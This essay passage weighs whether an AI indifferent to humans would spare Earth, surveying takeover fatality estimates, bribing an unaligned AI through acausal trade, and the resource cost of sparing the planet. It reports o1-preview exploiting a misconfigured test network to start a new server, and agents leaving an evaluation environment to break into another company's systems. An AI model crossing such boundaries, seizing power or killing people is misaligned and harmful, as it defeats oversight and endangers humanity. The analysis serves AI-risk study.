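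The Outer Space Treaty would be a weak guarantee that Earth stays reserved for biological humans. It binds states, and a state can withdraw on a year's notice. States must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, which would cover an AI that worked for a company but not one that had escaped its owner. The treaty also does not stop anyone from buying land on Earth. That land falls under the laws of nearly two hundred countries, and each would have to forbid sales to digital minds before the whole planet could be a reserve.

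### When the owners are no longer useful

Property rights can make humans very rich even if nobody needs their work. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, describes an economy with strong property rights and cheap machine substitutes for workers. Capital earns all the income, so humans who own it become wealthy. The rest need charity or redistribution, because wages may be too low to live on.

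Bostrom also imagines a poorer version, in which most humans might be idle rentiers "who eke out a marginal living on their savings", as quoted in *Superintelligence 18*. Anti-ageing medicine and virtual reality would exist, but most people might be unable to afford them. The reading group's host thinks this is unlikely. She expects people with some investments to do well unless others take too much of their property by theft or manoeuvring, or their population grows too fast.

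Landowners have a further problem, because land does not multiply as machines do. Suppose a million people own a region where each of them produces $50,000 a year. They like the place as it is, so output stays the same. When the world economy is $100 trillion a year, machine companies offer to rent the land for $5,000 a year per resident, and their offer then rises in step with the economy. The government taxes the land at 1% of the offered rent, whether or not the owners accept.

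| Doublings of the world economy | Region's share of the economy | Rent offered per resident | Land tax per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | $5,000 | $50 |
| 5 | 0.0016% | $160,000 | $1,600 |
| 10 | 0.00005% | $5.12 million | $51,200 |

After five doublings, residents could more than triple their income by renting out the land and moving away. After ten, the tax exceeds the value of everything they produce, even though nobody has raised the rate or broken a law. Ten doublings would take about 235 years at 3% growth, or ten years if the economy doubled annually. By then, the region's share of the economy has fallen a thousandfold, and its residents' political influence may well have fallen too.

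Residents who also owned part of the growing economy could pay the tax. If each started with shares that paid $50 a year, and the dividends grew as fast as the economy, the shares would cover the tax indefinitely. At a dividend of 5%, that would take only $1,000 of shares per person. *Superintelligence 17* mentions a proposal for governments to give every citizen a portfolio of shares at age eighteen and temporarily ban them from selling it. The portfolio would help residents pay the tax, but they could still take the machines' offer and leave.

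Since 2025, more people have discussed who will own capital. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would concentrate wealth among those who already own capital, and that preventing this would require steeply progressive taxes on capital, coordinated across countries. Such taxes could support people who own nothing. They would also give governments great power over human property, which later governments might use for other purposes.

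Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have debated the same prospect. One argues that citizens can vote themselves an income if the present political order survives, but that nobody should expect their property rights to survive if it doesn't. Another points out that people can now refuse work when the pay is too low, whereas after full automation everyone's income would depend entirely on politics and law. A third expects some enormously rich people to plunder any part of the universe set aside for the poor, and doubts that kinder rich people could stop them, because scruples would put the kinder ones at a disadvantage.

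The political order could also survive but gradually stop serving humans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen without any AI planning a takeover. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need goes away. A government that gets its revenue from automated industry has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil states do now. Companies sell more to machines and less to people. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, since people with less money have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to protect their incomes.

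Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies and non-citizens have property rights in many countries without full political rights, yet few governments tax them so heavily that those rights become worthless. Governments hold back, they say, because extortionate taxes would destroy the gains from dealing with these owners. By the same reasoning, if digital minds ran the government and humans could not vote, humans would be safe from such taxes only while they had something to offer.

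A government could take biological humans' land without taxing them off it. Most states can already take private land for public use if they pay compensation. A legislature could buy out an entire reserve this way, and its courts could find that the owners had received a fair price.

Humans might ask for a constitutional ban on land taxes, sales and compulsory purchase within the reserve, but someone would have to enforce it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, one participant assumes a monopoly of power that keeps order between groups of copied minds. Another replies that any system would be feasible under that assumption, and that asking where the monopoly comes from leads back to a singleton.

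Rivalry between digital powers might give Earth some of the protection that a singleton could. If each power feared that another would gain from Earth's matter, they might agree that nobody should have it. States made a similar agreement about Antarctica, where a treaty in force since 1961 suspends their territorial claims and a later protocol bans mining. The arrangement doesn't depend on anyone in Antarctica being useful. But mining there would be extremely expensive, so the ban has not yet been tested by anyone with much to gain from breaking it.

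## Whether an AI indifferent to humans would leave Earth alone

Some people expect superintelligent machines to leave Earth alone even without a treaty or a guardian. They argue that Earth is a tiny part of the Solar System, so machines that can live almost anywhere would never need it.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky replies to people who use this argument to claim that building superintelligence is safe. Unlike the Sysop he designed earlier, which he imagined as caring about people, the superintelligence he considers here is one that nobody has managed to make care. He argues that the size of the Solar System would not restrain it.

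### The billionaire and the $77

Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky. Machines that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and lose only that fraction of their energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire who then had about $170 billion, for $77, which is the same fraction of his fortune. Arnault could easily spare the money, but that doesn't mean he would give it to anyone who asked. Similarly, machines that could easily spare Earth's sunlight wouldn't necessarily do so.

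Wealth makes a gift easier to afford, but it doesn't give a rich person a reason to make it. Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault bought things at random for $77 each, he would run out of money after about two billion purchases, far fewer than the number of things he could buy. Similarly, an AI that gave away its wealth at random would probably give none to Earth.

People on Earth would be asking the AI not to take sunlight they already have, which is different from asking for a gift. Most of us think it is worse to take $77 from a stranger than to refuse him $77. An indifferent AI would not share this view, because holding it means giving some weight to other people's claims.

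Humans might instead offer to pay for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 out of Arnault by selling him a single cookie. Arnault might value the cookie at more than $77, but he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere.

Defenders of trade often appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's discovery that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia trades Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs.

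| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Both countries save time by trading, even though Freedonia makes both foods faster. But the example only compares trade with no trade, and leaves out conquest. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, so if taking Sylvania's land would save it two, Freedonia would do better to take the land.

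The example also assumes that the Sylvanians will survive whatever happens. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many could no longer earn the cost of their hay, and their owners sent them to glue factories. For trade to protect Earth, humans would have to use its sunlight to make something that the AI valued more than anything it could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if humans could do this.

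### A planet that machines might need

James Lovelock, the chemist who proposed that life helps to keep Earth habitable, argued in his book *Novacene* (2019) that Earth's living things might be useful to machines even if human workers were not. He expected electronic beings to replace humans as the leading intelligence on Earth, but thought that neither electronic nor organic life could cope on an ocean planet much hotter than about 50 °C. Plants and plankton help to cool Earth by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, so the machines would want to keep them alive.

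Lovelock's argument that living things keep the planet cool would give even a selfish machine a reason to preserve the biosphere, but only if the machine had to live on Earth. Moravec's robots do well in sunlit vacuum, away from oceans and weather. Machines that did stay could cool the planet with sunshades instead of forests. The argument also protects humans only indirectly, because plants and plankton do the cooling, while human industry has been warming the planet. Lovelock hoped the machines would enjoy watching people, much as people enjoy watching a garden grow, but an indifferent AI would not have that reason to keep humans around.

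### Why an AI would want all the sunlight

An AI that needed a few gigawatts and then stopped growing would never take Earth's share of sunlight, so Yudkowsky has to explain why at least one AI would want everything.

His simplest answer is that AI companies would not stop at an AI that was content with little. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer or do new engineering, which takes persistence. Training that rewards an AI for solving increasingly hard problems should therefore make it more tenacious.

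Yudkowsky compares an AI indifferent to humans to the chess program Stockfish, which defends every pawn although it has no feelings about pawns. Stockfish searches for moves that lead to a win, and keeping a pawn usually helps. A programmer could make a version that gives pawns away once a win is certain, but that version would be more complicated.

He also doubts that easygoing people are a good guide to how an AI would behave. People who seem unambitious may never have had the chance to run the world, so nobody knows what they would do with it. A lazy AI could also be dangerous because its easiest option might be to build a hard-working AI to do everything for it.

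The chess comparison does not fully support his sunlight argument, which requires an AI that always has a use for more resources. Stockfish plays relentlessly during a game but stops at checkmate. An AI could work just as relentlessly to cure a disease and have no use for a second star once it had finished.

Yudkowsky also argues that training might give an AI a jumble of goals, perhaps a hundred. Limits on a goal's scope or the effort it deserves would be extra machinery that training wouldn't necessarily supply. If more energy would always help the AI achieve even one of these goals slightly better, it would have a reason to surround the Sun to capture its energy. This argument is better because it requires only one unlimited goal among many. But one goal in such a jumble might also concern humans.

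Yudkowsky cited a 2024 test of OpenAI's model o1-preview as evidence that AIs were already becoming tenacious. The model had to break into a server and find hidden text, but a fault in the test stopped the server from starting. The model scanned the network and found that a setup mistake gave it access to the software that ran the test servers. It tried to repair the broken server, failed, and then started a new copy with an instruction to print the hidden text. OpenAI reported that its own security did not depend on the barrier the model had bypassed.

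That model is long out of date, and later agents have gone much further. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief investigation of OpenAI agents that had left their test environment during a security evaluation and broken into another company's systems. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Both cases suggest that an AI agent may cross a boundary people have set if doing so helps with its task. That is a problem for a reserve that relies on machines respecting its boundary. But in neither case were the agents trying to get land or sunlight for themselves. An agent that breaks into a company to learn about its score may have no use for Earth, and nobody has yet tested an AI capable of taking over a planet.

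*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same case for general readers. It argues that a superintelligence with alien goals would not need people as workers or trading partners, and would not keep them as pets if it could make something it liked better. It also would not leave them alone, because it could use Earth's resources too. Its power plants and factories might make the planet too hot for people well before anything blocked out the Sun.

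### What a little concern could buy

Yudkowsky argues that the size of the Solar System would not protect humans from an AI that did not want to keep them alive. He does not claim that keeping them alive would take a large share of the AI's resources. At 100 watts each, eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a minute fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted to keep them alive could do so without using the rest of the Solar System.

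Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) had already listed other reasons why a wholly indifferent AI would destroy life on Earth. It could burn the biosphere as fuel. By Soares's rough recollection, the living things on a square metre hold about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on that area. Even an AI that could reach many asteroids would still gain energy by burning the forests, provided that doing so released more energy than it used. Humans might also build a second superintelligence that could become a rival, and Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill the humans than to watch them all.

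The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that Soares should put numbers on these benefits. Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. He argued that even a very faint preference for keeping humans alive, or for being rid of them, would outweigh that gain. He therefore thought the argument should focus on whether an AI would care slightly about humans, a question Soares had largely set aside.

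A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. Christiano observed that humanity would spend much more than that on things such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or honouring gods that most people doubt exist. AI preferences will probably be messy too, since they would come from training on human culture, and humans would have created the AI and dealt with it. He could imagine the chance that an AI cares a little about humans being as low as 50%, but not 10%.

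He was not saying that an AI takeover would be safe. He put the chance that it would kill billions of people at around 50%. But he blamed this less on indifference than on

- wars between AIs, in which a few days' delay could decide the winner,
- weak AIs that kill people because they cannot control them in any other way,
- AIs with particular wishes about Earth or its people, such as turning the planet into a data centre.

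If AIs went to war with each other, they could all prefer to spare Earth and still ruin it, just as rival powers in a race could.

Soares answered that he had not thought much about the question, and that his post was only about AIs that do not care at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expected such an AI to make an improved imitation and let the originals die. He compared this to people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. He also doubted that AIs would fight for long, because he expected one to gain a decisive lead.

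Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment. He answered the point about rivals by saying that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human. Running them would take little energy compared with feeding the human, and far less than a trillionth of the resources the AI would eventually own. He also told Soares that most people care more about whether their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies, so if humans would probably keep a small share, it would be misleading to say that everyone will die. Soares rejected the charge but added a line at the top of the post saying it was about truly indifferent AIs.

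If Christiano's estimates of what an AI would give up by sparing humanity are roughly right, an AI that is not at war would not need to care deeply about humans to spare them. But nobody in this exchange argued that an AI with no concern for humans, and nothing to gain from keeping them, would leave them Earth.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Christiano's case leaves open how often a slight concern would be enough. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tries to estimate this in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If AIs seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions, he expects that about half of all living people would die, and he puts the chance of literal human extinction at about 25%. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

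Greenblatt's largest estimate concerns industrial expansion. AIs that built as fast as they could might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, and everyone would die unless the AIs had some reason to prevent it. He thinks keeping people alive would delay the AIs by less than a year, probably less than a month, and that they would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

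He estimates an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care about people themselves or because they hope for payment from someone else who does. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, so the chance that the motive exists and is enough is about 70%.

It could fail in several ways. An impatient AI might treat a month's delay as a serious loss. Rival AIs might be unable to agree to slow down together. Or an AI might never get around to it, as people and organisations seldom act on their smallest priorities. However, Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that the AIs would care enough to spend more than a thousandth of their resources on humans.

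| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people on average |

Together these give the 25% chance of extinction. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average death toll across both outcomes is around half of humanity.

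The takeover figures matter because slight concern for humans would do little to lower them. If an AI thought killing a billion people would noticeably improve its chance of winning, it would not give up that advantage for people it barely cared about. Some readers in the forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expect killing during a takeover to be the main danger. One argues that an AI only slightly cleverer than humanity would have to worry about missiles and sabotage, so releasing a deadly virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replies that human coups often kill few people, and that an AI building up power slowly might gain nothing from killing and could provoke a stronger response. Another reader answers that coup leaders want living subjects to rule, which an AI would not need.

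Even if these numbers are right, the chance that such an AI would leave Earth to humans must be lower than the 75% chance that humanity survives, though Greenblatt does not say how much lower. He says an AI with very little motivation to spare humans might destroy the biosphere and keep people in shelters. It might also upload them, which he does not count as death if they agree or would be happy with it on reflection. By his estimate, preserving Earth would take the most resources, keeping human bodies alive somewhere would take fewer, and keeping everyone as an upload would take perhaps only a trillionth of all resources. An AI trying to satisfy a faint concern for humans with as few resources as possible would start with uploads.

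Other people who accept his general approach get very different numbers. One commenter on the Redwood Research page gives only a 10–15% chance that AIs would have even a small reason to keep humans. Most of that comes from possible deals with aliens, and only about one percentage point from the AI's own preferences. The commenter argues that engineers who could make an AI care about humans in a lasting way would probably also have prevented the takeover.

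### Paying an AI to spare Earth

An AI with no concern for humans might still spare them if it got something in return. The people on Earth would have nothing to offer, so someone else would have to provide it. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi suggests that a luckier humanity could do so if it had built a superintelligence it could trust and settled a large part of the universe.

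In one proposal, humanity would run many simulations of civilisations about to build powerful AI. Whenever an AI took over a simulated world, the people outside would watch what it did. To pass, it would have to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans in peace. It would also have to change its own code so that it could never harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It would have to do all this early, before it was clever enough to tell whether its world was real. If it passed, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. They would not punish an AI that failed, but would give it at most a computer to run on.

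An AI that took over the real Earth could not rule out that it was in one of these tests. Suppose it wants as many planets as possible and thinks there is a chance *p* that it is in a simulation. If it spares Earth, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it isn't, so on average it gains 10*p* and loses 1 − *p*. It should spare Earth whenever *p* is greater than one in eleven, or about 9%. Sparing Earth would also cause some delay, which could matter much more to the AI than one planet, and Matolcsi says the simulators should raise the reward to make up for it.

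Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 mailing-list post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom mentions it in *Superintelligence*. It is a form of acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate but can each predict what the other will do. Humanity in the lucky world gives up some planets there, and in return the AI in the unlucky world leaves people alone.

Soares objected in the comments that the simulations themselves make no difference. An AI that cares about the whole of reality would not be swayed by how many of its copies are in tests. Its decision would depend on how much the lucky humans own and how much of it they would offer in trade. Matolcsi grants this for a perfectly rational AI, but he thinks the first AI to seize power might not be perfectly rational. An AI that reasoned more naively might be swayed by the thought that most minds in its position are in a simulation.

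Soares also doubted that the survivors would have enough to offer. He used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world keeps splitting into branches where different things happen. If a doomed humanity would have needed 75 lucky coin flips to survive, it would survive in only one part in 2^75 of the branches, or about one in 4 × 10^22. A hundred billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each contain 10^22 stars, so the survivors could give up everything they owned and still not offer one star for each doomed branch.

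Matolcsi replied that humanity's fate cannot be so firmly fixed, since a war that halted chip production or an illness at the wrong moment could change it. If 75 coincidences stood between success and failure, he said, Soares's own work on AI safety could hardly matter, and Soares would do better to buy bed nets against malaria. Soares answered that people don't yet know which outcome is fixed, so it is still worth trying. He accepted that far fewer coincidences would be needed starting from fifty years ago, since different people would then have been born. But he said those survivors would be more distant relatives, with a vast number of failed humanities to rescue and no special reason to choose this one.

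Soares later gave up part of his case while the two men were working out the terms of a bet. He had argued that rescuers would waste most of their effort on civilisations that never existed. He now accepted that they could wait until a real species in their region was about to build a dangerous AI, and bargain with that AI. He also conceded that the share of aliens who would honour such a bargain was not vanishingly small. But he still thought the arrangement amounted to the AI selling humans to aliens, and that anyone sold this way should expect a strange future rather than a pleasant one.

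The survivors might also refuse to pay. Matolcsi promises now, while he is frightened, to pay from his own share if he lives to see the good future, because he might feel less generous once he is safe. A commenter compares this to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi thinks the adult might well keep the vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money. Shulman and Bostrom found the same difficulty in bargains between humans and digital minds, except that here humans would be the powerful party with nothing left to gain.

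Whether the prospect of a trade would protect an Earth reserve depends largely on what the buyer wants. An AI could scan everyone's brain, let the bodies die and keep the scans in case it ever met a buyer, and Soares considers it plausible that aliens would buy them. A participant in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes argues that storing scans would suit the AI better than keeping Earth. Curious collectors might want the stored minds as much as kind rescuers would, and a buyer who preferred a living planet could rebuild one. Only a buyer who insisted that biological life continue without interruption would pay to have Earth left as it is.

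Matolcsi, one such buyer, would give the AI ten planets for leaving people on Earth alone, minus something for each person killed in the takeover. He would give only two if the AI killed everyone's body and kept them as uploads, provided he was satisfied that the uploads had experiences like those of living people. If enough buyers shared his tastes, even an indifferent AI would have a reason to keep a reserve for biological humans. But the AI would have to guess at those tastes, and other buyers might offer more for something else.

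### What an AI would be caring about

The dispute depends on how likely an AI is to have a small but positive concern for humans, and on whether that concern would lead it to do what humans want. No experiment has settled either point, and the probabilities people offer are personal judgements. Greenblatt revised his in the later discussion, where he gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would give them the incentive to do so, but only if the AIs took acausal trade seriously and nobody outbid the rescuers. He also put the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people at about 35%, up from his earlier estimate.

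Some of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "caring slightly" about humans: giving them a small share of resources, or having a weak preference for their survival. A commenter points out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of his fruit money on apples. If sparing Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI would lose a hundred billion stars, and a mild preference for humans might never outweigh what it could do with them.

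Greenblatt means a different kind of caring, in which the AI will give up a billionth of whatever it has. He thinks this is natural enough, since even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Another commenter replies that humans are unusually insensitive to large numbers, and that a mind with this habit would reason badly about many other things. Greenblatt's example is a fair answer to the claim that no intelligent mind could care in this way, but it doesn't show that training would produce such a mind.

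Even an AI that cared enough about humans to act on that concern might not do what is good for them. One participant suggests that an AI that liked having humans around might be satisfied with imitations that take few resources to make, as a child who wants a pet may be satisfied with a plush toy. If an AI's small wishes can affect what happens to humans, its peculiar wishes can too. It might want to make Earth as law-abiding as possible, or to create as much rewarding work as it could for a personal assistant. Greenblatt accepts that some AIs might have unwelcome wishes about people, and that some results could be worse than death.

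A commenter on Soares's post describes a kind of care that would fit a reserve much better. An AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of any being that matters morally. It would not want to create humans if there were none, but because they already exist and have a home, it would avoid trampling on them. It would treat intelligent octopuses the same way. Such an AI would have a reason to leave existing humans where they are, whereas one that only liked humans could keep them anywhere or make new ones.

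Greenblatt doubts that humans who met aliens wanting to go on living on their own planet would kill them to build computers there. Another participant responds by imagining a planet whose inhabitants believe that the best possible future is for everyone, including their children, to be turned into paperclips. He expects many humans to demand intervention, even though the inhabitants would object strongly. An AI that cared about people might likewise favor intervening in a reserve where parents still let their children grow old and die.

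## What sparing Earth would cost

Most arguments for a reserve assume that an AI that cared only slightly about people, or a utilitarian who had made a bargain with them, would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. The usual estimates of this loss are accurate, but only for a civilisation that already controls the Sun. A younger civilisation would give up far more. At any stage, a civilisation might lose more from delay than from giving up Earth's sunlight and rock.

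### Sunlight and rock

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, according to Yudkowsky. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, the light is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of that light with an area of π*R*², so its share is *R*²/4*d*². Yudkowsky uses 6.4 million metres for *R* and 150 billion metres for *d*. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives a figure of 12 trillion watts for the power humanity controls, so Earth receives roughly 14,000 times as much.

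The smallest possible loss is 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, but a simple gap in a swarm of collectors would lose more, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth. If the swarm were halfway between the two, the gap would have to be about 700,000 kilometres across for people to see the whole Sun, which is five millionths of the swarm's area. Most of the light through that gap would miss Earth. The builders could catch it with more collectors further out, which would reduce the loss to the minimum.

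Earth has only about three millionths of the Solar System's mass, but a much larger share of the matter that builders might want. Nearly all the rest of the mass is in the Sun and the giant planets, which are mostly hydrogen and helium. Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so builders who wanted rock and metal, and could not easily mine the giant planets, would give up half of their best supply by sparing it.

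Builders might not need Earth's rock to capture the Sun's energy. A sphere of collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would have an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, and at one kilogram per square metre, Mercury alone could supply the material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about a seventh as much energy as lifting it off Earth, and taking Earth apart would use the Sun's entire output for about a week. Builders would therefore want the sunlight that reaches Earth, and Earth's surface, long before they could use most of its rock.

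The loss of matter is also easier to reverse than the loss of sunlight. If builders left Earth alone for a million years, its rock would still be there, but they could never recover the sunlight it had received in that time.

### One galaxy in how many?

Bostrom proposes the Milky Way as a reserve, which is one galaxy out of the hundred billion in the passage that Haggstrom quotes. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies in the accessible universe, which makes the Milky Way's share five times as large.

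Galaxies also differ greatly in size, and the Milky Way is a large one. Ord estimates that it emits 4 × 10^37 watts of light and that everything within reach emits 4 × 10^46. Measured by light, the reserve would take up one part in a billion of what is within reach, a hundred times Bostrom's fraction.

These figures assume travel at close to the speed of light. Ships limited to a tenth of that speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter. The Milky Way's light would then be about a millionth of the total.

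A reserve of one planet hardly registers on this scale. Earth's sunlight is about four parts in 10^30 of the light within reach.

### The price while industry is young

All these shares compare Earth with what a civilisation could eventually use. An AI that has just taken power has only the factories, mines and power stations that humans built, and nearly all of them are on Earth. If it left Earth alone at that point, it would have almost nothing to work with.

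The table compares the sunlight that reaches Earth with the power an expanding industry already has, starting from today's 12 trillion watts.

| Power already in use | Doublings from today | What all of Earth's sunlight would add |
|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion watts | 0 | About 14,000 times as much |
| 1.7 × 10^17 watts | 14 | As much again |
| 1.7 × 10^20 watts | 24 | 0.1% |
| The Sun's whole output | 45 | 4.5 parts in ten billion |

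So sparing Earth becomes a small sacrifice only late in the expansion. An industry that doubled every year would take about 24 years to grow until Earth's sunlight equalled only a tenth of a per cent of its power, and it could do a lot of damage to the planet before then.

The energy stored in living things loses its value in the same way. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a rough figure of ten days' sunlight stored per square metre. If that holds for land on average, all the plants and animals on land contain around 2 × 10^22 joules, enough to run human industry at its present level for more than fifty years. The Sun gives off that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. An indifferent AI would therefore have a reason to burn the forests early on, but hardly any reason later.

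Earth remains important as long as its factories build every machine used in space, because industry there can grow only as fast as those factories can supply it. Earth's share of industry starts to fall quickly once factories on the Moon, Mercury or the asteroids can build more factories. If this space industry began at a thousandth the size of Earth's and doubled every year, it would catch up in ten years and be a thousand times larger after twenty.

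### Data centres in orbit

Since 2025 several companies have announced plans to run AI on satellites, which might look like computing starting to leave Earth. Solar panels produce much more energy in a sun-synchronous orbit than on the ground, because this orbit passes near the poles and can keep a satellite in almost constant sunlight. The companies also avoid planning disputes and long waits for a grid connection.

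Google's Suncatcher design is a cluster of 81 satellites that would fly within about a kilometre of the cluster's centre and exchange data by laser (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025). The researchers estimate that if launch prices fall to $200 a kilogram, power in space could cost about as much per year as power on the ground. At $300 a kilogram, which they think possible by the mid-2030s, launching a kilowatt of solar power would cost about $1,200 for each year of use.

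That second figure seems to cover only the launch, not the cost of the satellite itself. The example Starlink satellite weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt and lasts about five years, so launching it at $300 per kilogram comes to $1,200 per kilowatt per year.

SpaceX has made the most progress with regulators. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission authorised it to launch Starmind, a constellation of up to a million data-centre satellites. Voice&Data's *SpaceX gets US clearance for 1 mn orbital data centre satellites* (2026) lists the deadlines: a first working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full million by 2040. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has promised a first launch in late 2027.

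Existing hardware is much more modest. According to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites*, the startup Starcloud ran an advanced AI chip on a satellite in late 2025 and Google did the same in October 2026. Blue Origin has applied to build its own constellation.

A licence for a million satellites is also a poor guide to how many will fly. Head Topics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026), which reprints a Reuters story, says that about 17,000 satellites are now in orbit and that operators sometimes ask for more than they intend to launch. Mathur's *Data centres in space* reports that Amazon, which has a rival satellite business, suggested SpaceX might need centuries to launch them all.

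Independent estimates of the cost are mostly discouraging. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that a satellite would need 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators to deliver a megawatt to its computers. The radiators are necessary because a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Including the rest of the spacecraft, the total mass would be between 34 and 59 kilograms per kilowatt.

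On the ground, the buildings, power supply and cooling for a kilowatt of computing cost $10,000 to $40,000. An orbital data centre weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt could match that only if building and launching it cost a total of $250 to $1,000 a kilogram. SpaceX's public price for a Falcon 9 launch is about $3,400 a kilogram, which is 3.4 to 13.5 times as much and doesn't include building the satellite. Turyshev thinks orbital data centres will first make sense for processing data that satellites have collected, so that less has to be sent down.

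Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, is more hopeful about launch costs. He compares a gigawatt in orbit with a gigawatt on the ground, where construction costs $35–60 billion and running costs are about $0.9 billion a year. He puts the launch at only $2 billion, assuming Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt and a price of $200 a kilogram. With Turyshev's masses, the launch would cost $7–12 billion at that price and $116–200 billion at the Falcon 9 price. The case for orbit therefore depends on Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is still testing.

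Van Berkel's main concern is communication between satellites. Answering users' questions with a finished model could work well in orbit, because a single satellite might handle each request. But training a leading model requires thousands of racks of chips to keep exchanging results, and lasers like Starlink's would provide roughly a thousandth of the capacity of cables. He estimates that training in orbit would cost at least a hundred times as much as on the ground, though he calls his cost model crude. Google's researchers envisage lasers a hundred times faster, which would close much of the gap. Even so, he thinks it is optimistic to expect competitive training in orbit within ten years.

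*Deep Tech to Space* (2026), which draws on a study funded by the European Space Agency, similarly describes orbital data centres as technically feasible today but not yet able to compete with ground-based ones on cost.

Even if SpaceX launched all million satellites, they would generate little power compared with the Sun. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports a peak of 250 kilowatts per satellite, so the full constellation would generate up to 250 gigawatts. That is about 2% of the power humanity controls now, and less than one part in 10^15 of the Sun's output.

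These satellites would also still depend on Earth, and at this stage moving computers into space would put more demands on the planet. Companies would build the satellites from Earth's metal and silicon, mostly to serve customers on the ground, and replace them about every five years. At Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a million satellites would weigh about ten million tonnes, so two million tonnes would burn up in the atmosphere each year. Van Berkel cites a US government simulation in which just 10,000 tonnes a year changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C.

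### The cost of delay

Sparing Earth could also delay the first expansion into space, and some galaxies would pass out of reach in the meantime. Ord calculates that a signal sent today could reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. This radius shrinks by about one light-year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion each year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year.

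At the same rate, the loss is 0.02% after a million years and about 20% after a billion. Slower ships reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that delay reduces the number they can reach by nearly the same proportion at any speed above 2% of the speed of light. His figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating as the standard model of cosmology predicts, though he notes that some evidence casts doubt on this.

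Ord's figures provide a check on the estimates that Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and Christiano gave of the loss from sparing humans. A month's delay loses one part in 60 billion and a year's delay one part in 5 billion, so Greenblatt is right that the loss would be well under a billionth. Christiano's range, from a trillionth to a billionth, corresponds to delays of about two days to five years.

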